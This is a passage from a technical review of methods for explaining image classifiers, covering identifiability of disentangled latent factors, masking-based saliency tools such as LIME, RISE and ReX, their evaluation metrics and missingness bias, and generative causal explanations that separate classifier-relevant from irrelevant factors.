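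A factor test on a classifier has the same weakness, because its result depends on the generative model as the earlier result depended on the diet. The row classifier outputs "no bar" for all 343 images with no black row, but the rival that checks for at least five black pixels outputs "bar" for 108 of them. A test whose generative model drew only clean white backgrounds would never show this difference, while one whose model often drew clutter would show it constantly. Running the test with several generative models would give some idea of how much the result varies.

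Spirtes and Scheines call an effect *determinate* if every way of carrying out the intervention gives the same result. When they change their numbers so that heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, the effect on heart disease becomes determinate, but the effect on another disease that depends on HDL alone remains ambiguous. Similarly, setting an image feature to a value has a determinate effect on a classifier if the classifier gives the same answer to every image with that value. This is true for all values of a feature only if the feature fully determines the answer.

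The visual cause always meets this condition, which is one advantage of the definition, but for a classifier the visual cause is just the output. The full list of pixel values also meets the condition. A pixel intervention is unambiguous as long as the tester states the baseline value, which "removing" a pixel leaves unspecified. A tester would like something between the output and the pixels, a short list of meaningful factors that together determine the answer, so that changing one while holding the rest fixed has an unambiguous effect. A single named concept is unlikely to be enough for a real network. Researchers who work on disentangled representations hope that a generative model could learn the whole list.

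### Learning factors without labels

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that images alone are not enough to identify the latent factors. If z = (z₁, …, z_d) is a list of at least two statistically independent factors, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z.

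Suppose a decoder g turns the true factors z into images. A second model could use the scrambled factors ẑ = f(z) and a decoder that first unscrambles them and then applies g. Both models produce the same images with the same probabilities. A representation that is disentangled with respect to one model is entangled with respect to the other, and we can't tell from the images which model is right. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) add in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even an infinite supply of images wouldn't help.

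Two Gaussian factors make this concrete. Let z₁ be the length of a bar and z₂ its brightness, each measured from its average and scaled to have variance 1. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the axes leaves it unchanged. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Both new factors have variance 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of z₂ and z₁, which is zero, so they are independent because they are jointly Gaussian. ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ therefore pass every statistical test that length and brightness pass. But raising ẑ₁ makes the bar longer and brighter, and raising ẑ₂ makes it shorter and brighter. Rotation alone works only for round distributions like this one. For others, such as uniform distributions, one can convert each factor to a Gaussian, rotate,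 and convert back.

If a classifier answers "long" whenever z₁ > 0, then with the original factors, changing the length can flip the answer but changing the brightness can't. With the rotated factors, the rule becomes ẑ₁ > ẑ₂, so changing either one can flip the answer. The classifier's answer really does change in each case, but a tester who sees the bar get brighter as ẑ₂ rises and calls ẑ₂ "brightness" will wrongly conclude that the classifier uses brightness.

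The theorem covers arbitrary generative models, but real images may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. Machine-learning researchers call a method's built-in preferences its *inductive biases*. Locatello and colleagues argue that these have to suit both the model and the data, and that researchers should state them explicitly. Some methods also use information beyond the images. The generative causal explanations in the next sections, for instance, use the classifier's output. In the bar example, that would single out the length axis, but only because the classifier already depends only on length.

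The same paper tested whether existing methods had suitable biases in practice. The researchers trained more than 12,000 models, using six kinds of VAE designed for disentanglement, seven datasets of mostly simple objects, six strengths of the disentangling penalty and 50 random seeds. They knew the true factors and scored every model on six measures of disentanglement. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest was due to the random seed, which often made a model with a bad setting score higher than one with a good setting.

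Recognising the lucky runs took labels. Measures that need no labels, such as how well the model rebuilt its images, were of little use. Choosing settings that had worked on another dataset did at least as well as a random choice in 59.3% of trials, compared with about half expected by chance. The experiments used VAEs from 2018 with ten latent factors, which nobody would now choose to redraw a chest X-ray. But the theorem doesn't depend on the type of model, and a sharper decoder doesn't determine which latent axes match the meaningful factors.

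### Data that restore the factors

A set of factors is *identifiable* if the available data and assumptions determine it, apart from some harmless ambiguity. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the usual standard. Each learned factor Z_j must satisfy

Z_j = ψ_j(Z*_π(j)),

where Z* are the true factors, π reorders them and ψ_j is an invertible function of one variable. The model may list the factors in a different order, stretch them or turn them upside down, but may not mix them. Under a weaker standard, it recovers only blocks of factors and may mix those within a block. Neither standard supplies names, so a person still has to look at the pictures and decide what each factor is.

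The bar example shows why extra data can help. Two images that differ only in length, such as z = (1, 1) and z = (−1, 1), become (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41) in the rotated coordinates, so both numbers change. Given pairs like this, and the information that only one factor changes within each pair, a method can rule out the rotated axes. A second dataset in which length varies more than brightness would also help, because the rotated factors would be correlated there.

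*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea of pairs to factors that can cause one another. It proves that pairs of images from before and after a random intervention determine the factors and the causal graph between them, up to order and rescaling, even if nobody records which factor was targeted. This holds only under strict conditions. Each intervention must target at most one factor and cut it off from its usual causes, every factor must be a target in some of the pairs, and all other sources of randomness must stay the same between the two images. The paper illustrates the remaining ambiguity with a row of dominoes, where a model that records whether each stone is standing, counting from the front, is equivalent to one that records whether each has fallen, counting from the back.

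Video of a robot arm at work might come close to these conditions. The chest drain example would require X-rays of the same patient at the same moment, with and without the drain. A generative model could produce the missing X-ray, but only if it could already separate the drain from the disease.

Other results do not need pairs. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists alternatives that researchers have used, including sequences over time, shifts between datasets and several simultaneous views of one scene. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) uses separate datasets in which unknown interventions have occurred. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2025), Ng, Xie and colleagues object that this and many similar results need either interventions that cut a factor off from its causes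 completely or some knowledge of which datasets share a target. Their theorem requires neither and allows several factors to change at once.

The theorem instead assumes that each factor is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, and it needs many datasets that differ in sufficiently varied ways. Even with only two factors, one causing the other, it needs at least eight datasets. Under these conditions the full causal graph can be recovered, but a learned factor may still mix the true factor with some of its causes. For example, if smiling makes an open mouth more likely, the learned "mouth" factor could depend on both the smile and the mouth opening. A tester who changed the "smile" factor while holding the "mouth" factor fixed might then also open the mouth in the picture.

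*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) reviews a 2026 result that avoids such mixing and recovers factors up to order and scale. The result assumes linear relationships with Gaussian noise between factors, an observed context that changes these relationships in sufficiently rich ways, and a reference condition in which the factors don't influence one another. It's hard to say what that condition would be for a collection of photographs or scans.

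If two factors always change together in the data, no method can recover them separately. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make this point about sentiment and topic in language models in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. The same would be true of a hospital's X-rays if chest drains and treated lungs always appeared together.

The remaining option is to use labels. *Causal Flow-based Variational Auto-Encoder for Disentangled Causal Representation Learning* (Fan, Kou and Gao, 2023) also uses the example of smiling and open mouths, and argues that methods that force factors to be independent can't properly represent how the two are related. Its VAE is trained with labels for each concept and lets the concepts influence one another. *Disentanglement of Latent Representations via Causal Interventions* (Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie, 2023) instead uses pairs of images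 linked by an action that changes one factor, such as the pose or the lighting. Labels give the factors their intended meanings, but people choose those factors and the model only learns to generate them.

*Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (2025) notes that interventional data can be impractical to collect, and describes attempts to use observational data instead by assuming, for example, that the connections between factors are sparse. But human input remains common in methods that start from images. *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (October 2026) learns causal structure from colour images, but assumes that the concepts the variables represent are already known, along with the targets and values of the interventions.

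### From theorems to real images

A theorem about identifiability describes what a method would achieve with unlimited data and perfect training. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested three methods published from 2022 to 2024 on a fully controllable physical device, a tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera, and two rotating polarising filters. The five true factors were the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. An ordinary network trained with labels could predict all five from the images.

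One method was given 60,000 images, in datasets with an intervention on each factor in turn. The factors it recovered from simulated pictures of the tunnel had an average correlation of 0.891 with the true ones. On real photographs the correlation was 0.285, and five runs produced very different causal graphs. The researchers attribute this to noise in the lamp and camera, since the method assumes that the same factors always produce exactly the same image. A second method, CITRIS, uses sequences over time and a record of which factor each intervention targeted. It failed on both simulated and real pictures. The third method compares several views of the scene, and it recovered the colours but not the filter angles.

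Gamella and colleagues say they can't rule out poor network design for the last two methods. Newer methods may also do better. Still, photographs of this tunnel are far simpler than faces or X-rays, and the researchers arranged the interventions to fit each method's assumptions.

Good scores in other papers don't prove that a representation captures the true factors and keeps them separate, either. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, built artificial representations with known faults and ran the standard measures on them. When the true factors were strongly correlated, a popular correlation-based measure gave scores of up to 0.97 out of 1 to representations that mixed the factors thoroughly. Another measure gave a perfect disentanglement score to a representation that had lost nine of ten factors.

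That paper also describes a problem that better scores wouldn't solve. In an electrical circuit, temperature, resistance, current and voltage are all real quantities, but two physical laws connect them, so only two can vary freely. A model that learns all four and one that learns only temperature and current are both correct, and the choice between them depends on the purpose. The same problem arises with an oval lesion, where length, width and area are all sensible factors but any two fix the third. A tester who asks a generative model to double the area hasn't specified whether the lesion should grow longer or wider.

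## Experiments that mask pixels and regions

The simplest masking experiment hides one patch of a picture at a time. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's confidence in the correct class at each position. Confidence dropped where the square covered something the classifier needed. But hiding one patch at a time misses evidence when the classifier can rely on other evidence elsewhere in the picture, just as changing single pixels misses both black rows in the three-by-three image. Later methods therefore mask several places at once.

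*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into superpixels, greys out random selections of them and runs the classifier on each version. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's score from which superpixels are visible, giving more weight to versions close to the original. Each superpixel's coefficient is its importance. LIME never splits a superpixel, so if one contains part of a dog and part of a sofa, both parts get the same importance.

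RISE, introduced by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, doesn't need superpixels. It makes small random grids of black and white cells, enlarges them smoothly to the size of the picture, and uses them as masks. The importance of a pixel λ is roughly the classifier's average score over the masks that leave the pixel visible:

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (E[M] · N)) Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(λ)

Here, I is the picture, M₁ to M_N are the masks, f is the class score, and E[M] is a pixel's average visibility. Petsiuk and colleagues avoid switching pixels on and off independently, partly because such fine-grained changes can act like adversarial noise.

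Suppose each pixel of the three-by-three image has an even chance of turning white, and the score is 1 for "bar" and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.34 over masks that show a given black pixel and 0.23 over masks that show a given pixel of the middle row. The map therefore picks out the two black rows, but it doesn't show that either row alone is enough for the label "bar".

### How ReX finds a sufficient pixel set

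LIME and RISE output scores, and a person has to decide which scores are high enough to matter. ReX uses its scores to guide a search for a sufficient pixel set, which it then checks on the classifier. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* describes the steps:

1. ReX cuts the image at random into four rectangles, which are the first superpixels.
2. It reveals every combination of rectangles, masks the rest and runs the classifier. There are 15 combinations with at least one visible rectangle, but the answer for the whole image is already known, so 14 remain to be tested.
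3. It gives each rectangle a *responsibility* for the answer. A rectangle that is sufficient by itself gets 1. If two rectangles are sufficient only together, each gets 1/2. A rectangle that contributes nothing gets 0.
4. It cuts the rectangles of a successful combination into four again and repeats the test. If two rectangles are needed together, it leaves one fully visible while cutting up the other, then swaps them. By default it pursues only the successful combination with the smallest area, and it stops when a rectangle has fewer than ten pixels or when all four have the same responsibility.
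5. It divides each rectangle's responsibility equally among its pixels, repeats the whole procedure from 20 random starting partitions and combines the results into one map.
6. It ranks the pixels by responsibility. Starting from a fully masked image, it reveals them in that order until the classifier gives the original answer again.

The repetition in step 5 matters because a single partition may not show where to look. For example, if the important object lies exactly where the four rectangles meet, all four are equally necessary. In the paper's example, a ResNet50 recognises a bus even though a person is standing in front of the middle of it. One partition gives a crude map. More partitions produce two peaks, one on either side of the person, and after 100 the strongest is around the rear tyre. That tyre alone is sufficient for "bus", while the set around the front tyre must also include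 a sliver of the rear one.

The paper's pseudo-code computes responsibility differently from step 3. It gives a rectangle a responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other rectangles that have to be masked before masking this one changes the answer. Two rectangles that are both necessary would each get 1 instead of the 1/2 in the paper's worked example, and two that are each sufficient alone would each get 1/2 instead of 1. The two rules could rank pixels differently, but step 6 tests the final set on the classifier under either rule.

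The final set is sufficient but not always minimal, because step 6 only adds pixels and never removes any. If the map gave all six black pixels of the three-by-three image the same score, ReX might reveal two from each row before completing either, and end with five pixels when three would be enough. The search also assumes that the most important pixels lie in the most important rectangles. The paper notes that this assumption can fail, especially for adversarial images, but reports no such case in practice.

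### The 2026 evaluation

The researchers compared ReX with eight other tools on a ResNet50, and with seven of those tools on a ConvNeXt-Large and a vision transformer. The ResNet50 and the newer ConvNeXt-Large are *convolutional* networks, which slide small filters over the picture. A *vision transformer* cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a list of items called tokens.

The pictures came from four collections. Three were standard: Pascal VOC 2012, a sample of ImageNet, and ECSSD, which has complex scenes with hand-drawn outlines of the main object. The researchers made the fourth, "Photobombing", by pasting black patches onto ImageNet pictures where the patches would not change the classifier's answer.

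The other tools don't output sufficient sets, so the researchers ran ReX's extraction step on every tool's ranking. The table gives the average size of the resulting sets on ImageNet as a share of the picture.

| Tool | ResNet50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
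| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 38.7% | 13.9% |

Grad-CAM uses the activity and gradients of a late layer inside the network, and GradientSHAP estimates Shapley values from gradients. ReX, LIME and RISE need only the classifier's output, yet ReX produced smaller sets than Grad-CAM. All the tools in the table needed more pixels for the vision transformer. Grad-CAM did very poorly on that model, perhaps because its designers built it for convolutional networks.

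Comparing sizes favours ReX, because it searches for small sufficient sets while the other tools were built to rank pixels. Results on the other measures were more mixed. With the ResNet50 on Pascal VOC, 64% of ReX's pixels fell inside the human outline of the object, twice the share of the next best tool. But on ECSSD the share was 62%, behind Grad-CAM (67%) and LIME (65%). It isn't clear that a high share is good, since Petsiuk and colleagues had already objected that this kind of scoring penalises a map for correctly showing that a classifier labelled an image "car" because of the road.

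On the Photobombing pictures, 97% of ReX's pixels lay outside the pasted patch, against 85% to 92% for the other tools. But KernelSHAP scored 92% with sets that covered two-thirds of the picture, so the patches must have been fairly small, and a random set of pixels would probably have scored about as well.

### Insertion and deletion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed two ways to grade a saliency map without asking people. The *deletion* curve plots the classifier's confidence in the original class against the share of pixels removed, as the tester masks pixels from most to least important. If the map is good, confidence should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. For the *insertion* curve, the tester starts with an empty or blurred picture and reveals pixels in the same order. A good map should then make confidence rise quickly, so the area is large.

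The ReX evaluation divides both areas by the classifier's confidence in the untouched picture. An insertion score can exceed 1 because the classifier is sometimes more confident in a partly revealed picture than in the whole one. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, ReX had the best insertion score, 1.11, followed by Grad-CAM (1.01), LIME (0.99) and RISE (0.89). But with the vision transformer, LIME beat ReX on all four collections, so the paper's general conclusion that ReX outperforms the others on insertion is too strong.

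ReX did much worse on deletion, where lower scores are better. With the ResNet50 on ImageNet it scored 0.34, while GradientSHAP had the best score, 0.10, even though GradientSHAP's sufficient sets were more than eight times as large. The ReX paper argues that deletion is a poor measure of an explanation's quality when a picture contains several sufficient sets. Its example is a photograph of a starfish with a very good insertion score, 0.97, and a supposedly poor deletion score, 0.32. The responsibility map has four separate peaks, each of which yields a set of pixels sufficient for "starfish", so confidence stays high until the tester has deleted pixels from all four. A photograph of a bison whose map has only one peak has a deletion score of 0.1.

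Chockler and colleagues use these extra peaks to search for several explanations. They place a circular "searchlight" over the responsibility map, mask everything outside it, and move or enlarge it until the visible pixels are sufficient. A map tuned for a low deletion score might lack the smaller peaks that this search relies on.

The three-by-three image, with white as the baseline value, shows why the two curves can disagree. A ranking that puts the whole top row first restores "bar" after three insertions, but it takes four deletions to remove "bar", because the bottom row is still there. A ranking that starts with one pixel from each black row removes "bar" after two deletions but needs at least four insertions to restore it. No ranking is best at both, because a ranking does well on insertion by starting with one sufficient set, and on deletion by starting with the smallest change that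 flips the answer, which in Halpern's terms is an actual cause. So the paper is right that a high deletion score doesn't make the starfish explanations wrong. But deletion still measures how little has to change before the classifier changes its answer, which a user may want to know.

GradientSHAP's low deletion scores may be an artifact of the masking rather than evidence that it finds important pixels. Gradient-based maps tend to be speckled, so deleting the pixels they rank highest leaves many small holes in the image. These holes may make the classifier's confidence collapse regardless of what the deleted pixels showed.

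### Is the classifier reacting to the mask?

Every method so far runs the classifier on pictures with large grey, black or blurred areas, which are rare in training data. The main objection to masking is that the mask itself, rather than the loss of what it covers, may cause a flip. Petsiuk and colleagues note, for example, that if the visible region on a plain canvas happens to be oval, the classifier may label it "balloon".

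Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet picture with the average colour. A ResNet50 trained on normal pictures classified 76.7% of normal pictures correctly, but only 0.5% of the damaged ones. New ResNet50s trained on pictures damaged in the same way classified 63.5% of the damaged pictures correctly. Most of the information needed was therefore still in the remaining tenth of the pixels, and the original network must have failed largely because it hadn't been trained on pictures like these. The comparison isn't perfect, since the new networks may have learned to use cues that the original one ignored.

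Hooker and colleagues turned this into a benchmark called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It deletes the pixels that a saliency method ranks highest, trains a new network on the damaged pictures and measures how far accuracy falls. Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that ROAR is biased towards blurred saliency maps. Blurring a map can't add information about the classifier, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Deleting the top-ranked pixels of a blurred map removes solid blobs, which a network can't easily reconstruct from their surroundings. On bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71% after the researchers deleted half of the pixels at random, but 28% after they deleted a random rectangle of the same area. Neither deletion used any knowledge of the classifier. Retraining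 therefore reduces the problem of unfamiliar pictures, but the shape of the mask still affects the result.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied which wrong predictions masking produces. They blacked out small square patches in 10,000 ImageNet pictures and classified the results with a ResNet50. The network labelled a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. Over all the pictures, its predictions shifted towards a few classes that resemble a pattern of black squares, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least important patches first. Once a quarter of the picture was gone, the new predictions had little relation to what it showed.

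This badly damaged the LIME explanations of the ResNet50. When Jain and colleagues computed them with eight different baseline colours, the regions ranked most important overlapped between colours barely more than randomly chosen regions would. They then masked the top-ranked regions to see how quickly the network's answer changed. LIME's ranking for that network did no better than a random ranking or one computed for a different type of network.

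The effect may be more dangerous in medicine. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". Masking patches away from the tumour changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Across many scans, masking shifted answers towards "healthy". Some of this shift is correct, because a random mask sometimes hides the tumour. But the shift persisted when the researchers didn't mask the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

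This objection applies less to some masking results than to others. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, note that a classifier's confidence in one class can fall in many ways, because any of ImageNet's 999 other classes can take its place. It is much harder to raise confidence in one particular class by accident. They found more artefacts when they searched for the smallest region whose removal lowered the score than for the smallest region that kept it high. ReX's final sets are of the second kind. If a classifier still labels a picture "starfish" when only 3% of it is visible, the mask alone is unlikely to be the cause.

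The search that leads to those sets is more vulnerable to errors caused by the mask. When a combination of rectangles fails in step 2, the mask may have caused the failure even though the visible rectangles contain good evidence, and ReX may then discard a region that matters in the full picture. Masks can also mislead more easily when a classifier only distinguishes "tumor" from "healthy", because a mask that shifts the output towards "healthy" can make a set of pixels look sufficient for that answer.

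### Filling the gaps

Chang and colleagues propose replacing the hidden pixels with something plausible. In principle, the classifier's score for class c when it sees only part of a picture should be an average over everything that could be in the hidden part:

p(c | visible) = E[p(c | visible, hidden)], with the hidden part drawn from p(hidden | visible)

FIDO learns a probability of keeping each pixel in an image. It repeatedly samples a mask from these probabilities, fills in the removed pixels with a generative model, and adjusts the probabilities towards the smallest region that preserves the classifier's score. The generative model approximates the distribution of the removed pixels given the ones that remain.

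Chang and colleagues compared three simple fillings (average colour, blur and noise) with three that use the surrounding picture: a local average, a VAE and a GAN. After random masking, the ResNet's confidence in the correct class was higher with the VAE and the GAN than with the other fillings. The GAN also gave the most compact maps, with the fewest important pixels outside the human-drawn box around the object. Another measure combines the size of the highlighted area with the classifier's confidence in a crop of it, and lower scores are better. The GAN scored −0.02 and the simple fillings scored 0.73 to 0.84. The GAN was worse than the simple fillings at recovering the whole box, which the researchers expected because a compact explanation needn't cover the entire object.

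They acknowledge that the results can only be as good as the generative model. Even a perfect model would restore hidden cues, like the snow behind the husky, and it could make an irrelevant input look sufficient. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the function ignores the second of two identical inputs. A tester who keeps only that second input still gets the correct output, because the generative model restores the first from it. Realistic filling makes the picture more like the images the classifier was trained on, but it also brings back correlations in the data that the test was meant to exclude.

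### Classifiers that can cope with masks

Developers can also train the classifier to handle masked pictures instead of repairing the pictures. When Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on pictures with half of the patches missing, masking changed its answers much less often, and LIME's ranking for that network now beat both the rankings made for other networks and the random one. This is a good solution for a developer willing to deploy the retrained network, but it is less useful for an auditor who has to explain an existing classifier, because the explanation would be of a different network.

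Vision transformers allow a neater solution because they process a picture as a list of patches, so a tester can delete a patch without putting anything in its place. Jain and colleagues found that a vision transformer usually kept its answer even after losing large parts of the picture, and that when the answer did change, the new one was usually related to the old one. The test required no retraining, but the tester needs access to the inside of the network, which a company selling a diagnostic tool may not allow.

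Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and fit a small linear formula that adjusts its class scores for masked pictures so that its predictions match those for the unmasked originals. This greatly reduced the drift towards particular classes and often worked as well as retraining or better, though retraining worked best on the brain scans. However, the formula is fitted to reproduce the original prediction even when the mask hides the tumour, and it uses only the scores, not the picture. It could therefore cancel some of the effect that the tester wants to measure.

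*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* argues that a picture with a patch over it is a valid input, since real objects often block one another from view. The paper's Photobombing pictures are meant as examples. This is a convincing defence of the causal claim. If masking some pixels with a given baseline value changes the classifier's answer, then masking those pixels with that value made the difference, however odd the picture looks.

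It is a weaker defence of using the result to learn what the classifier relies on in ordinary pictures. The researchers placed the Photobombing patches to keep the answer the same, so the collection can't show how often patches mislead a classifier. The patches also left most of the picture visible, whereas ReX's final images hide about 97% of it for a ResNet50. The flatworm picture that the network classified as a crossword puzzle was a valid input too, and the black squares did cause that answer, but the network doesn't normally use them to recognise flatworms.

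### Where the evidence is, and what it is

If a masking result holds with several ways of filling the masked region, or on a classifier that handles masked images well, it is good evidence of which regions the classifier relies on. Masking can show that a classifier recognises a bus from one tyre, or a racket from a tennis player's shorts, without anyone having to guess in advance that those regions might matter.

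Masking a region removes all of its properties at once. Hiding a tyre removes its round outline, dark colour, tread and position near the ground, so the test can't show which of these affected the classifier's output. Some properties also have no specific location. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Every superpixel is sepia, so no list of present and absent superpixels can express the rule.

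Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of several sheep, one of them black, in which a ResNet50 also detects a cow. The RISE map for "cow" highlights the black sheep. They suggest that the network may have been trained on too few black sheep, which would mean the animal's colour caused the error. That is plausible, but the map would look the same if the network had responded to the animal's pose or the shape of its head. Testing the explanation would require changing only the sheep's colour.

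## Experiments with latent factors learned for the classifier

A generative model could change only the black sheep's colour if one of its latent factors controlled the colour of the wool and nothing else. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee such a factor because images alone don't determine the factors, as Locatello and colleagues proved. Two methods from 2020 and 2021 also use the classifier itself, which every tester has. Its output helps train the generative model to separate factors that affect the classifier's answer from those that don't. Neither method needs labelled concepts.

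### Two groups of factors

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues developed the earlier method in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*. Their generative model is a VAE with two groups of latent factors, α and β. The K factors in α should change the classifier's output, while the L factors in β account for everything else that varies in the dataset and should not affect the output. A decoder g turns a full list of factors into an image X, and the classifier turns X into class probabilities Y.

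```
α ───► X ───► Y
       ▲
β ─────┘
```

Both α and β affect the image, so the arrows don't distinguish them. They differ because training searches for a decoder in which α controls whatever the classifier uses. Each factor is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, so no factor causes another.

The method measures the influence of α by its *information flow* to Y, a quantity that Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani introduced in 2008. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y when someone sets α:

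I(α → Y) = E_α [ Σ_y p(y | do(α)) log ( p(y | do(α)) / E_α′[p(y | do(α′))] ) ]

"do(α)" means that an intervention gave α its value. Replacing p(y | do(α)) with p(y | α), the probability of y when α happens to have that value, gives the ordinary mutual information I(α; Y), which measures correlation. Information flow and mutual information usually differ. For example, the reading on a boiler's pressure gauge has high mutual information with the pressure inside, but no information flows from the reading to the pressure.

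In this graph, observing α is equivalent to setting it because α comes from a random number generator, so Y doesn't influence α and nothing influences both. A computer can therefore estimate the information flow by drawing random factors, decoding them and running the classifier. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prefer this measure to an average effect, which misses influences that leave the average unchanged.

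In the earlier example of a bar with independent length and brightness, if the classifier answers "long" for bars of above-average length, setting the length determines the answer. Length therefore has an information flow of 1 bit, the maximum for two equally likely answers, and brightness has an information flow of zero. When the factors are rotated by 45 degrees, each has an information flow of 0.28 bits, although together they determine the answer.

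### The training objective

Training looks for the decoder that maximises

I(α; Y) + λ · D(p(g(α, β)), p(X)).

D measures how closely the generated images match the distribution of real ones, and λ sets the weight of D. If λ is too small, changing α may change the classifier's answer by producing images unlike any in the dataset. If λ is too large, the classifier has almost no influence on the factors. The method also needs the gradient of the classifier's probabilities with respect to the pixels, so despite the paper's title, it doesn't work on a classifier that returns only an answer.

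The paper gives a procedure for choosing K, L and λ:

1. Start with no α factors and ignore the classifier. Add β factors until the match with the data stops improving.
2. Convert one β factor into an α factor. Raise λ until the match is about as good as in step 1.
3. Repeat step 2 until the information flow stops rising, and keep the settings from just before that point.

A simple case shows what the objective finds. Suppose an image has N pixels with independent, normally distributed values, and the classifier is p(y = 1 | x) = σ(aᵀx), where σ is the cumulative normal distribution. The vector a is the classifier's *normal vector*, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two answers. The decoder is X = wα + Wβ + ε, with one α factor, N − 1 β factors and noise ε of variance γ. The vector w and the columns of W all have the same fixed length. Averaging over β and the noise gives

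p(y = 1 | α) = σ( α aᵀw / √(1 + ‖Wᵀa‖² + γ‖a‖²) ).

Both answers are equally common whatever the decoder does, so the information flow is greatest when α leaves the least doubt about the answer, which requires the fraction to be as far from zero as possible. The numerator is largest when w is parallel to a, and the denominator is smallest when every column of W is perpendicular to a. The columns of W can also be perpendicular to one another, which gives the best match with the data. Both parts of the objective therefore favour the same solution for any λ above zero.

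If the image has two pixels and the classifier uses their total brightness, then a = (1, 1). The α factor brightens both pixels. The β factor brightens one and darkens the other, which leaves the total unchanged.

Now suppose the classifier answers "yes" only if both pixels are brighter than average. The information flow is greatest when both α factors point in the same diagonal direction, brightening both pixels, because the answer changes fastest that way. Most people would instead describe this classifier with two factors, one per pixel. Matching the data pushes the directions of the α factors apart, so the result depends on λ.

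The classifier's output can separate α from β, but it doesn't determine the individual axes within α, whatever the value of λ. The objective scores the α factors jointly, so a decoder with rotated α factors produces the same images and gets the same score. If training settles on particular axes, it does so because of the design of the VAE, not the classifier. The paper also analyses a variant that scores each factor separately, which does depend on the axes, but it uses the joint version in its experiments.

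### Digits and clothes

The first experiment used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The classifier distinguished 3s from 8s with 99.6% accuracy. The procedure chose one α factor and seven β factors, with λ = 0.05. Changing α opened or closed the loops that distinguish an 8 from a 3, and the classifier's prediction changed with them. Changing the β factors altered features such as slant and stroke thickness but not the prediction.

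O'Shaughnessy and colleagues set these pictures beside maps from four other tools:

- LIME scored superpixels.
- DeepSHAP approximated each pixel's Shapley value, using the structure of the network.
- Integrated Gradients summed the gradients at each pixel while the digit faded in from a black image.
- L2X trained a second network to select the four small squares most informative about the answer.

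All four show where the evidence is, but unlike the α and β factors, they can't distinguish the shape of a loop from the thickness or rotation of the strokes in the same pixels. This comparison covers only one 3 and one 8 and has no numerical score, so it illustrates a difference in what the tools can show and doesn't measure their accuracy.

The α factor may also reflect the digits more than the classifier. A classifier that checks only the upper loop and one that checks only the lower loop would both do well on ordinary 3s and 8s. Because the decoder has to draw plausible digits, changing α would probably close both loops at once for either classifier, and the two explanations would look the same. Masking one loop at a time could tell the classifiers apart.

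In the second experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on small pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats from Fashion-MNIST. It reached an accuracy of 95.2%, and the explanation used two α and four β factors. They encoded each validation picture, replaced one factor with a random value, decoded the result and ran the classifier on it. Accuracy fell considerably when they replaced an α factor but hardly at all when they replaced a β factor. They also reported accuracy on pictures that the VAE had rebuilt with no factor replaced, which shows how much of any drop comes from rebuilding alone. Since training rewards influence in α, the difference between α and β factors mainly confirms that the training worked.

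The information flow from the two α factors to the output was 1.03 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes. According to the paper, this means someone who knew only the α factors could predict at least 95% of the classifier's answers. But the calculation averages over images the decoder generates, so it doesn't cover real images with features the decoder never produces.

The α and β factors can be well separated even when the generated images are poor. With a VAE that had only 8 filters per layer instead of 64, changing an α factor still changed the classifier's answer and changing a β factor still did not, but the images only weakly resembled the clothes in the dataset.

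### StylEx

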